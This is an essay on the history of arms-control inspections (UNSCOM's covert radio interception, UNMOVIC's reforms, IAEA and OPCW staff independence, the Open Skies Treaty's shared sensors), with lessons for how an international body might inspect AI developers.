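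UNSCOM achieved a great deal with this borrowed help. A UN panel reviewed its work in early 1999, and *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported long-range missiles. It had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, some of them unfilled, and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents. It had also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had hidden until 1995.

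### How the eavesdropping worked

By the mid-1990s, Iraq was moving documents and equipment by truck to keep them away from inspectors. UNSCOM concluded that the security forces organising this also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who monitored those frequencies to find hidden weapons would therefore also hear about Saddam's security.

Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces the fullest account of what followed, a Washington Post report of 8 January 1999 based on accounts from US and UN officials. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine officer, proposed that Israeli intelligence supply radio scanners and recorders for inspectors to carry. Ekéus approved the plan in 1996. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States, where analysts decoded them. Some contained warnings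 to weapons sites that inspectors were on their way. The transcripts came back too late to catch anyone, but they helped UNSCOM understand how Iraq hid things.

UNSCOM took the risk of collecting the signals but relied on governments to read them. In September 1996, Ekéus gave the CIA's director, John Deutch, a memo complaining that UNSCOM had undertaken three of these missions that year and had not seen the data, according to Gellman in *UNSCOM colluded with US*. Early the next year, Ekéus warned members of the Security Council that the search for weapons could also yield information useful for tracking Saddam.

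In March 1998, the United States took over the operation and replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent intercepts by satellite to the NSA. Only UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the results. The NSA supplied only partial transcripts, unlike the complete ones Israel had supplied. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at the NSA's headquarters.

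A separate operation came to light on 2 March 1999. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarised another Washington Post report that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The Post's sources said that UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and that they had nothing to do with finding banned weapons.

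### Admissions, accusations and denials

US officials confirmed the radio interception in January 1999. They also admitted that the United States had kept some of the material, including information that might help to destabilise Saddam's government. They called this a bonus from work that UNSCOM had requested, and said it had proved of little value. These admissions are the strongest evidence in the case because they went against the interests of the US government, which had previously denied using intelligence gathered through UNSCOM for its own purposes.

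State Department spokesman James Rubin issued a narrow denial, saying that, as far as he knew, Washington and UNSCOM had never gathered intelligence together "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, pointed out that this did not rule out an operation meant to find weapons that also produced information useful for other purposes. Butler said that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody or helped others to spy.

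Ritter blamed the American takeover. In *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch 1999), he said that the United States had not run the earlier operation and that his team threw away anything it heard about Saddam's personal safety. He said the Americans then "bullied their way in" and gave UNSCOM nothing back. Ritter had a grievance, since the Americans had cut off his own access, partly because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. US officials said they had cut off only Ritter and still passed on everything relevant. UNSCOM could not easily check this, because the NSA controlled the flow of intelligence.

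| Claim | How well established |
|---|---|
| The US intercepted Iraqi security forces' radio messages through UNSCOM's work | US officials confirmed it |
| Washington kept some of the material for itself | US officials confirmed it |
| The US took over in 1998 to control the intelligence | Ritter said so; US officials cited the inspectors' safety, and Butler denied handing over control |
| The US used the operation to try to bring down Saddam | Unnamed advisers to the UN secretary-general alleged it; the State Department denied it |
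| Technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment | Unnamed US officials said so; the White House would not comment directly, and Butler and Ekéus denied knowing |
| The intercepts helped to choose targets for airstrikes in December 1998 | Unproven |

The advisers had their own reasons to talk. Some acknowledged to Gellman that Secretary-General Kofi Annan hoped to press Butler to resign, though Annan's spokesman said publicly that he had no evidence UNSCOM had assisted US intelligence. The claim about airstrikes is based on the targets American and British forces bombed, which included the headquarters of organisations that UNSCOM had been tracking and the home of the man who ran both the concealment effort and Saddam's security. The choice of targets is suggestive, but American planners could have learned about these places in other ways.

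Ekéus later became more critical. In the 2000 interview, he said that he had kept the listening multinational and that any undercover operation would have been "stupid beyond belief". Two years later, he told Swedish radio that the United States had sought information on Saddam's movements and that there had been attempts to provoke crises that could justify military action. He said Russia and other Security Council members had also tried to manipulate UNSCOM, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002). But The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors* noted that he was unclear about which incidents happened during his tenure, so it is hard to tell how much he saw himself.

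### What the exposure did to UNSCOM

For years Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying, and Ekéus had been able to fight such charges. When a Russian newspaper claimed in the mid-1990s that UNSCOM was advising the United States on bombing targets, he asked the Russians for proof and eventually got a retraction. After January 1999, his successor could no longer dismiss the general accusation of spying as propaganda.

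The exposure made it much harder for the inspectors to return to Iraq. Iraq had already stopped inspections in August 1998 and blocked routine monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff had left just before the December airstrikes. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States and Britain wanted Iraq fully disarmed before the Council lifted sanctions, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift them and rely on monitoring. Time reported that the latter three also wanted to replace UNSCOM. The exposure gave them a good argument for what they already wanted. In February 1999, Butler announced that he would not seek another term.

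The damage was still evident in September 2002, when Iraq's UN ambassador circulated a letter citing Ekéus's radio interview as proof that the Americans had placed spies in UNSCOM (Aldouri (2002), in *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*). Iraq had lied to inspectors about its weapons for years, but the American spying gave it a respectable reason to refuse inspectors.

### UNMOVIC and the rule of one-way intelligence

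Amorim's panel proposed most of the reforms. It recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible, buy monitoring equipment independently, and be able to interpret aerial and satellite images itself. Governments could still supply intelligence, but the relationship with them "should be one-way only". Eleven of the panel's 20 members, including Duelfer, came from UNSCOM, so the panel was not hostile to it.

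In December 1999 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Inside Defense reported that eleven members voted in favour and that China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. China and Russia could have vetoed the new body, so their abstentions suggest they could tolerate it but did not want to endorse the terms.

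Hans Blix, a Swede who had led the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's chairman and wrote its organisational plan. Under this plan, nearly all staff would be international civil servants paid by the UN. Blix could accept experts lent free of charge by governments only in special circumstances. UNSCOM's remaining staff could apply for the new jobs but had no right to them. UNMOVIC's funding came from Iraqi oil sales, so it did not depend on donations from the governments most interested in its results.

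Intelligence could enter UNMOVIC only through Blix or a single office. The official in charge of that office would assess each tip and share sensitive material only with Blix and people he named. UNMOVIC would give no intelligence in return, but it could ask suppliers to clarify a tip and tell them what kind of information it wanted. It needed this exception because a vague tip is of little use without follow-up questions. Even under the new rule, though, a supplier could learn from those questions what inspectors already knew and where they planned to look.

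The one-way rule would have forbidden UNSCOM's arrangement, in which it gave recordings to foreign agencies and got back whatever they chose to share. It would not have stopped technicians from hiding antennas in a camera system, because they did so without asking permission. An inspectorate can prevent that only by controlling its own equipment or letting the inspected country examine it.

Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. Inspectors started work on 27 November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. The new staffing rules may have made it easier for Iraq to let them in, but the threat of war was probably the main reason it did.

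### What UNMOVIC found

By the time the inspectors left in March 2003, UNMOVIC had made 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. UNMOVIC told the UN Security Council (2003) that it gave no notice of its visits and almost always got in promptly. It saw no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew when it was coming. UNSCOM had constantly worried about such advance knowledge.

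UNMOVIC found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but it found a small number of empty chemical munitions and ruled that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, was illegal. The IAEA (2003) reported that by 17 March Iraq had destroyed 72 of these missiles and 47 warheads under UNMOVIC's supervision.

Foreign intelligence helped inspectors less than its suppliers had expected. Britain used about 30 pieces of intelligence to give UNMOVIC leads on 19 sites, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. UNMOVIC visited seven of them, examined part of an eighth and searched a ninth with ground-penetrating radar. According to the IAEA, Blix later said that intelligence from all sources had led to discoveries in only three cases: a stash of nuclear documents, some missile parts and several empty chemical warheads.

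In June 2003, after the invasion, Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but cautioned that hidden items might still exist (Blix 2003, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*). The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the occupied country, could interrogate scientists and go wherever it liked. Its first head, David Kay, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong", as quoted in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors proved to*. Kay's successor, Duelfer, reported later that year that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. American troops found old chemical shells in the following years, but these dated from before the 1991 war.

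UNMOVIC's cautious findings were much closer to the truth than the confident claims of the American and British governments, which invaded Iraq anyway. The 1999 reforms had dealt with Iraq's complaints about the inspectors, but staffing rules could not make Washington act on the inspectors' findings.

### Missing a violation or serving the supplier

Inspectors should still use intelligence. Suppose Iraq had hidden weapons at one of 2,000 plausible sites. An inspectorate that visited 411 sites at random would have a 21% chance of finding them. If an intelligence service supplied a list of 20 sites with a 50% chance of including the right one, visiting those 20 would be more likely to find the weapons than visiting the 411. These numbers are invented, apart from the 411, and the tips UNMOVIC received suggest that real lists can be far worse. But an inspectorate cannot know how good a list is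 before it starts checking.

A government that supplies intelligence to an inspectorate can also steer it without receiving anything in return, by naming some sites and not others or by withdrawing help when it wants to avoid a crisis. In *US `tried to halt weapons inspections'*, Gellman reported in 1998 that US officials had intervened with Butler at least six times to get him to cancel surprise searches or remove a controversial inspector, and had succeeded every time but one. He also reported that the United States and Britain had withdrawn a critical form of intelligence support that March. The United States was therefore eavesdropping through UNSCOM while also restraining it when a confrontation with Iraq would have been inconvenient.

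Having several suppliers reduces this power. UNSCOM was in a stronger position when three countries decoded its recordings than when it relied on the NSA alone. In an agreement between the United States and China, each would have intelligence on the other and could send tips to the verifier, which could record how often each country's tips proved right. Iraq had no such opportunity, because it was the only country under inspection. But the United States and China would each worry that the verifier's follow-up questions might reveal information to the other.

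AI inspectors could face the same overlap that UNSCOM found on Iraq's radio frequencies. A data centre that trained a forbidden model might also do work for the armed forces, and equipment that monitored the training could reveal that work too. Even if the inspectors wanted only information about the training, an intelligence agency that helped run the equipment would have a strong reason to keep the military information.

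### Whether Iraq's defeat makes the case exceptional

The inspections in Iraq were probably easier for an intelligence agency to exploit than inspections negotiated by both sides would be. The Security Council imposed them after Iraq had lost a war. Iraq could not reject inspectors because of their nationality or lawfully refuse them access to a site, and Ekéus said he had treated it as guilty until proven innocent. China would never accept such terms. It could demand the right to vet inspectors, escort them and examine their equipment, as Moscow did under the INF Treaty and New START. These rights would make it harder to hide an antenna in a camera system.

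But compulsion also kept the inspections going. Iraq had a strong reason to tolerate inspectors it considered spies, because it needed their approval to sell its oil. According to UNA-UK, Ekéus believed this reason disappeared in 1997, when US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright indicated that sanctions would stay. Iraq stopped cooperating the following year, despite the threat of bombing. A country that had joined an agreement freely could leave as soon as it caught an inspector spying, and might face no embargo or airstrikes for leaving.

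## Staff independence at the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates

Nearly all of UNMOVIC's staff were to be international civil servants, who may not seek or take instructions from any government. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev doubted that such people could be neutral. In 1961 the American columnist Walter Lippmann reported him as saying that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men".

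Khrushchev wanted to replace the UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, with three people, one each from the Western, communist and unaligned countries, and to give each a veto. He accused Hammarskjöld of siding with the West in the Congo, where the UN had sent troops. Hammarskjöld discussed the remark about neutral men in a lecture at Oxford in May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961).

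### Neutral men and neutral action

Hammarskjöld argued that an international official could have sympathies and ideals like anyone else and did not have to be "a neuter". The official's duty was to notice them and keep them out of his work, as a judge must. If he applied the rules honestly and a government objected, the conflict was "a sign of his neutrality". At a press conference two weeks later, Hammarskjöld accepted that there might be no neutral man, but said he believed in "neutral action by the right kind of man".

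If neutrality means having no stake in the result, Hammarskjöld was defending officials' impartiality rather than their neutrality. His position was sensible, but Moscow still could not tell whether an official was impartial, and one who secretly favoured the other side could also cite complaints against him as proof of his integrity. Khrushchev's plan would have required less trust, but it would have let any of the three leaders block a finding against his own side.

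### The rule against outside instructions

Article 100 of the UN Charter bars staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government, and bars governments from trying to influence them. Article 101 has the secretary-general appoint staff mainly for their efficiency, competence and integrity, while trying to recruit from as many parts of the world as possible. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Nationalist China proposed Article 100 in 1945. Most members rejected a separate proposal to let governments approve the appointment of their own citizens.

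The IAEA's statute contains almost the same ban on outside instructions, and also forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets they learn at work. The IAEA's staff regulations require them to swear on joining that they will act "with the interests of the Agency only in view". The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar ban for inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997.

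Both superpowers put pressure on this principle at the UN. In 1952 and 1953, American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of US citizens on its staff. The UN held that dismissing someone merely because a government suspected him would amount to taking instructions from that government. For decades, nearly all Soviet citizens on the UN staff were on temporary loan from their government, and some of them were spies.

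### Career, fixed-term and seconded staff

Officials can keep their oath more easily if their next job does not depend on breaking it. The three usual kinds of appointment differ in how much they create that dependence, how much they cost, and how much expertise they bring.

| Appointment | Loyalty | Expertise | Cost to the organisation | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Depends on the organisation for future jobs | Long experience of inspection, but technical skills may become outdated | Salaries and pensions | Low |
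| Fixed-term | Must find another job, perhaps with a government | Recent outside experience, lost when the contract ends | Salaries, plus frequent recruitment and training | High |
| Seconded | Home government controls the next job and often the salary | Specialists the organisation could not otherwise hire | Low if the government pays | High, and the government may recall people |

In 1945 the UN's preparatory commission concluded that officials seconded by governments, and "dependent upon them for their future", could not be expected to put the international interest first. Hammarskjöld welcomed some seconded specialists but thought short-term officials should make up no more than about a third of the staff. He also wanted to keep seconded officials away from work in which their nationality might embarrass them or the countries concerned.

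A *Vacancy Notice* from the OPCW (2017) offered inspectors a two-year contract and limited professional staff to seven years' total service. Such a limit spreads jobs among more countries and stops officials from staying for life, but the organisation loses experience quickly. If everyone served the full seven years, one employee in seven would leave each year, and current staff would have served three and a half years on average. With 25-year careers, one in 25 would leave each year, and the average would be more than 12 years.

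OPCW members have gradually relaxed the limit. The OPCW (2022) agreed to rehire some former inspectors, for up to three years according to its *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* notice. A year later, members acknowledged that the limit might be making the organisation's work harder and let the director-general keep up to ten people at a time for up to three extra years (OPCW, 2023). In March 2025 the OPCW decided that up to 20 posts at a time could go to former staff, who must normally spend three years away first (OPCW, 2025). They can serve another seven years but can return only once. Members will review this arrangement in 2027.

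Governments can also offer staff for free. In the mid-1990s more than 100 military officers, mostly from richer countries, worked in the UN's peacekeeping department while their own governments paid them. Developing countries objected that this gave rich governments too much influence. In 1997 the UN General Assembly restricted the practice to specialised skills that the UN lacked and to temporary, urgent needs. The department then lost most of these officers. In 2000 a UN panel found that the department had only 32 military officers at headquarters to plan and support operations involving 27,000 troops.

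The IAEA still accepts "cost-free experts", whom governments pay to work there. The United States has supplied many of them. These experts usually develop equipment, analyse data or train staff, and they must follow the agency's rule against outside instructions. The agency gets skills it could not otherwise afford, but the governments decide which skills to pay for. An expert who helps design a surveillance camera will also go home knowing its weaknesses.

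### The dismissal of José Bustani

Governments can also put pressure on an inspectorate by removing its head. In May 2000 the OPCW's members unanimously reappointed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, to serve until 2005. His first term still had a year to run. In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's executive council to call for his resignation. The motion failed, with 17 members in favour, five against and 18 abstaining.

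The United States then called a special conference of all the members. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the motion passed with the support of fewer than half of the delegations present. American officials accused him of poor financial management and of damaging staff morale. Bustani blamed political pressure and said the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions. He has also said Washington wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was considering war.

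Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the decision was political. *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, ruled that dismissing an international civil servant was an administrative decision even when the reasons were political. The judges called the conference's stated reasons "extremely vague" and found that Bustani had had no procedural guarantees. They concluded that letting members dismiss a director-general whenever they liked would leave officials open to pressure.

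The tribunal set aside the dismissal and awarded Bustani his remaining salary, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give to the OPCW, but had not asked for his job back. By the time of the ruling, the OPCW had another director-general and the United States had invaded Iraq.

Bustani's formal independence got him compensation and set a useful precedent, but it did not keep him in office. The OPCW had to pay the compensation, although the United States had led the campaign against him. A powerful government might well think that removing a director it disliked was worth a few years' salary, especially if someone else paid it.

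### The right to refuse an inspector

Inspected countries also have a say in which inspectors they receive. IAEA rules from 1961 allowed governments to object to individual inspectors. Under the IAEA's later model agreement for nuclear inspections, the agency needs a country's consent to each inspector. If the country refuses one, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the director general can refer them to the agency's board.

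The OPCW's procedure, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, has more safeguards against abuse. A country receives each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and accepts the inspector automatically unless it objects in writing within 30 days. It can object later without giving a reason, but the objection takes 30 days to take effect. Once the OPCW has notified a country of an inspection, the country can no longer remove anyone on that team, so it cannot wait to see who is coming and then exclude the best expert.

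The right to reject inspectors makes inspections more acceptable, since no government has to admit someone it believes is a spy. It also lets a cheating government exclude the people most likely to catch it. Iran has used the right repeatedly. It barred 38 IAEA inspectors in January 2007, soon after the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2010 it rejected two more, saying their reports were incorrect, while the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, defended their impartiality (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors*, 2010). Amano said the problem was "not the number of inspectors, but the quality and experience", according to the Associated Press (2010).

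In September 2023 Iran barred several inspectors who specialized in uranium enrichment. Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, protested that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) admitted that the move was "formally permitted" but called it disproportionate. In June 2024 the board asked Iran to reverse the decision (IAEA, 2024), but the board could not send inspectors whom Iran had refused.

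### Douma: dissent inside an independent inspectorate

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, during a Syrian government attack. Medical workers and activists reported a chlorine attack from the air. The United States, Britain and France blamed Syria and bombed it a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. Syria and Russia claimed that rebels had staged the attack.

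The convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but the OPCW (2025) reported that no member had requested one since 1997. Governments may fear embarrassment if they request one and inspectors find nothing. The OPCW instead investigated Douma through a fact-finding mission it had created for Syria. The mission's mandate did not allow it to identify who was responsible, but in March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

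Leaked documents then showed that two OPCW inspectors had dissented. Ian Henderson, an engineer, thought two gas cylinders at the scene had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, complained that edits to a 2018 draft had misrepresented the evidence, and he questioned whether the victims' symptoms were consistent with chlorine. Supporters of the two men alleged that American officials had met the team that summer and told it that Syria was guilty. Even if they did, the meeting would not clearly have broken the rule on independence, because the officials would have been briefing the team rather than instructing it.

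The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020 he said that Henderson had not belonged to the mission and that Whelan had left the organisation in August 2018, before the mission did most of its work. Both men had previously left the OPCW and returned for limited terms. This turnover may have made the disagreement harder to resolve internally.

The inquiry was about breaches of confidentiality and did not settle whether the dissenters' science was right. Bustani, the former director-general, wanted the OPCW to hear them out. Russia invited him to address the UN Security Council in October 2020, but Western members voted to prevent it.

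In January 2023 a second OPCW team, which did have the power to assign blame, found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name. The team considered 70 samples and 66 witness statements, and examined the theory that rebels had staged the attack. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them into denying the attack.

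This evidence makes the OPCW's conclusion much more convincing than the claim of a staged attack. The staff's formal independence helped the OPCW publish a finding that two of its members, Syria and Russia, strongly opposed, but it did not give the organisation a trusted way to settle a disagreement among its experts. The second team also worked for the OPCW, so governments that distrusted the first report had an easy excuse for dismissing the second. Findings from an outside scientific panel with access to the samples and the dissenters' calculations would have been harder to dismiss.

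### Iran: charges of bias and leaks

Iran has accused the IAEA of bias for about two decades, and has some reason for suspicion. In 2009 American diplomats reported in a cable that Amano, who was about to take over the agency, was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including how to handle Iran. WikiLeaks published the cable in 2010. The diplomats may have exaggerated to please Washington, and Amano could have sympathised with the United States without taking orders from it. Even so, Iranian officials could hardly be expected to trust his integrity after reading it.

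The accusations became more serious in June 2025. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, starting a 12-day war in which it killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused Grossi of preparing the way for the attack and the agency of giving Israel confidential information, including scientists' names. The agency denied taking sides or leaking, and Iran has not published convincing proof.

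During the war Grossi said that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. This is evidence of his impartiality, because it was unwelcome to Israel, which was justifying its attack partly by claiming that Iran was close to building one. Iran's foreign ministry complained that he had said it too late.

Leaks of confidential IAEA reports are a problem, though agency staff may not be responsible. On 13 November 2026, the IAEA circulated a confidential report on Iran to its member states. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) described it that day. The agency's staff have sworn to take no outside instructions and to keep secrets, but many diplomats who read their reports have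 made no such promise to the agency.

Iran suspended its cooperation by law in July 2025, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. They later returned, and by November 2025 they had visited many of the sites the strikes had not damaged, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2025). Iran still kept them out of the bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

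By November 2026 the agency had very little access in Iran. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that its only inspections there in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant. Its guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but it had not been able to verify Iran's stock since the June 2025 strikes. The agency put that stock at 440.9 kg, which Grossi has said could be enough for up to ten bombs. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on the day the strikes began.

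The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi had told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect. Iran has promised to resume full inspections when conditions allow, but it has told the agency that talks cannot proceed while President Donald Trump is threatening its nuclear sites.

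Iran has a strong argument that inspectors cannot work normally at sites that other countries keep threatening to bomb. But it benefits from the delay, because nobody outside Iran can confirm where the uranium is. Its concern about confidentiality is also reasonable. It complained in a letter to the agency that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Most inspectors would presumably refuse, but Iran cannot be sure.

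The staff's formal independence helped the agency establish a figure for Iran's uranium before the war, and Western governments still use that figure as their starting point. But independence could not protect the sites from attack or get the inspectors back in. Although the agency promised Iran impartial inspectors, it could not guarantee that governments would act impartially on their reports.

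### Who could inspect AI

An AI inspectorate would struggle to find independent experts. Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because training the most advanced models is so expensive. This would make the inspectors' task manageable, but most of the people who know how to train such models work for those companies. Most others with relevant experience work for government evaluators.

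Belfield proposes an international AI agency that could grow out of cooperation among allies and their government AI institutes. This would staff the agency quickly, but its first employees would have careers that depended on the United States, Britain and their partners. China would probably see it as a renamed Western body. The agency would need Chinese specialists from the start, though their oath to the agency might conflict with China's National Intelligence Law.

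Company experts would bring a different conflict of interest, because many own shares in their employers that could gain value if a competitor's model failed an inspection. An inspectorate could require them to sell the shares, but it would be harder to stop them from hoping to return to their old employers. The UN bases its professional salaries on those of the best-paid national civil service, which cannot match what leading AI companies pay. An AI inspectorate would probably need its own pay scale or have to rely on borrowed staff.

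Short terms would help an AI inspectorate keep its skills current, because testers who stop working with new models soon fall behind. This matters less in nuclear inspection, where an enrichment specialist's knowledge can stay useful for decades. But rotation increases the number of people who know the companies' secrets. An inspectorate with 50 testers on two-year terms would employ 250 people over ten years, compared with 50 if each stayed for the whole decade. Banning testers from working for any AI developer for a year or two after they leave would reduce the risk of leaks, but the inspectorate would probably have to pay people to accept the ban.

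The right to refuse inspectors would also cause more trouble in such a small field. Suppose 200 people were qualified and willing to serve: 80 Americans, 60 Chinese and 60 from other countries. If China refused every American and the United States refused every Chinese candidate, only 60 people could inspect both countries. A ban on last-minute refusals, like the OPCW's, would help, but the two countries might also need to agree to limit how many people each could reject.

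An AI inspectorate could follow Hammarskjöld's advice by matching the type of appointment to the task. Seconded experts could design tests and train colleagues, while long-serving international staff handled secret models and decided what the results meant. The inspectorate would still need a procedure for disagreements like the one over Douma, because AI test results are often open to interpretation. It could publish dissenting opinions with its findings and let outside scientists examine the test records, though companies would resist if those records revealed how their models worked.

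## Jointly certified sensors and shared data under the Open Skies Treaty

Governments could dispute the OPCW's findings on Douma partly because none of them had watched the inspectors gather and test the evidence. Under the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, rival countries photographed each other's territory from the air while both sides watched. Both had examined the cameras, and each could keep a copy of the pictures.

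In August 2017, a Russian Tupolev flew low through restricted airspace near the White House, the Capitol and the Pentagon, taking photographs with American permission (Bell and Wier, *Open Skies Treaty*, 2019).

President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed such flights in 1955. The Soviet Union refused because it considered them spying and thought the United States had more to gain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). By the time President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, both countries had satellites, so the flights would reveal less. The treaty came into force in 2002 and grew to 34 members, including Russia, Ukraine and most of NATO.

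### Agreed sensors with agreed limits

The treaty allows four kinds of sensor, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002). Cameras and video cameras may have a ground resolution no finer than 30 cm, meaning they can distinguish two objects that are at least 30 cm apart. The limit is 50 cm for infrared scanners, which detect heat, and three metres for radar, which works through cloud. Spitzer explains in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (2018) that the negotiators wanted observers to be able to recognise a tank but not study its antenna.

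Every sensor must be commercially available to all members, so no country has to accept a device it cannot buy and take apart. Planes may not carry equipment for recording electronic signals, except what the agreed sensors and the aircraft need to work. A similar rule in Iraq would have forbidden the antennas that technicians reportedly hid in UNSCOM's camera system. Open Skies inspectors also have the right to search for such equipment.

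### Certifying an aircraft

Before a new type of plane can fly a mission, any member may help examine it. Under the treaty's annexes, published by the American non-profit NTI, the country that owns the plane gives at least 60 days' notice, and each interested country can normally send up to four experts. The experts get up to three eight-hour periods to examine the plane on the ground. The owner must open panels and show them how each sensor works, and it may not read their notes.

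The plane then flies over a calibration target, a pattern of black and white bars of different widths. The width of the narrowest bar the experts can pick out on the film is the camera's resolution at that height. Because a camera shows finer detail from lower down, the experts use the result to set a minimum height for missions. If a camera could just separate bars 45 cm wide from 3,000 metres, it would reach the 30 cm limit at roughly 2,000 metres, and no crew could use it any lower.

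The experts analyse the pictures together and write a report. If the countries taking part cannot agree on it, nobody may use the plane for missions until they do. Countries that did not take part may not reject the conclusions.

### From notice to landing

A country that wants to fly over another gives at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrives. The host can then insist on supplying the plane, so that it need not worry about hidden equipment. If it does, it must provide sensors as good as the treaty permits, so that the visitors don't get a poor camera. The visitors can inspect the sensors before the flight and operate them in the air.

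If the visitors bring their own plane, up to ten of the host's inspectors can search it for up to eight hours with X-ray machines, ultrasound and video probes. They check that the equipment matches the certified version and that no other equipment is on board. The visitors escort the inspectors and count their tools afterwards, in case an inspector has left a device behind. The host can also demand a short demonstration flight over a calibration target. If a sensor's resolution is finer than allowed, the host can propose a higher minimum altitude or cancel the mission.

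The visitors choose the route after they arrive, and at least 24 hours must pass before take-off. The host can ask for changes, for example because of bad weather, but it cannot exclude any part of its territory from observation. The wait gives the host time to cover sensitive equipment, so the flights are better at monitoring bases and large deployments than at detecting anything small. The host normally has at least two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus a monitor at each sensor station. They can enter the cockpit, listen to the radio and watch the sensors operate.

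### Duplicate film

The crew may not transmit pictures from the air. After landing, they seal the film in front of both sides. If they have shot two original films, the side that did not supply the plane chooses which one to keep, so a country that tampered with one film could not be sure which it would be left with. If there is only one original, the visitors keep it and the host can have a copy made directly from it. Officials from the other side can watch the film being developed, and a test strip on each roll shows whether the processing has spoiled it.

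Any other member can then obtain a copy. This matters most to countries without spy satellites, which under New START would have had to take the United States' or Russia's word. Between April and July 2014, after fighting began in eastern Ukraine, Western members made about 20 flights over the Russian side of the border. Spitzer argues that joint control of the cameras and film makes these pictures much harder to falsify than satellite images. Russian officers were also on the planes, so Russia would have found it hard to dismiss a photograph as a fake.

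### Quotas and flights

Each country must accept as many flights a year as it has the right to make. The annual quota was 42 each for the United States and for Russia and Belarus combined, and 12 each for Britain, France, Germany and several others. No country could make all the flights allowed over a rival. The United States, for example, could make 16 of the 42 flights over Russia and Belarus.

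NATO members agreed not to fly over one another, so most flights were by Russia over Western countries or by Western countries over Russia. Treaty members made about 100 flights in 2017. Russia made 42 of these over NATO countries, including seven over the United States, and the United States made 16 over Russia and Belarus. By October 2019, treaty members had made 1,500 flights.

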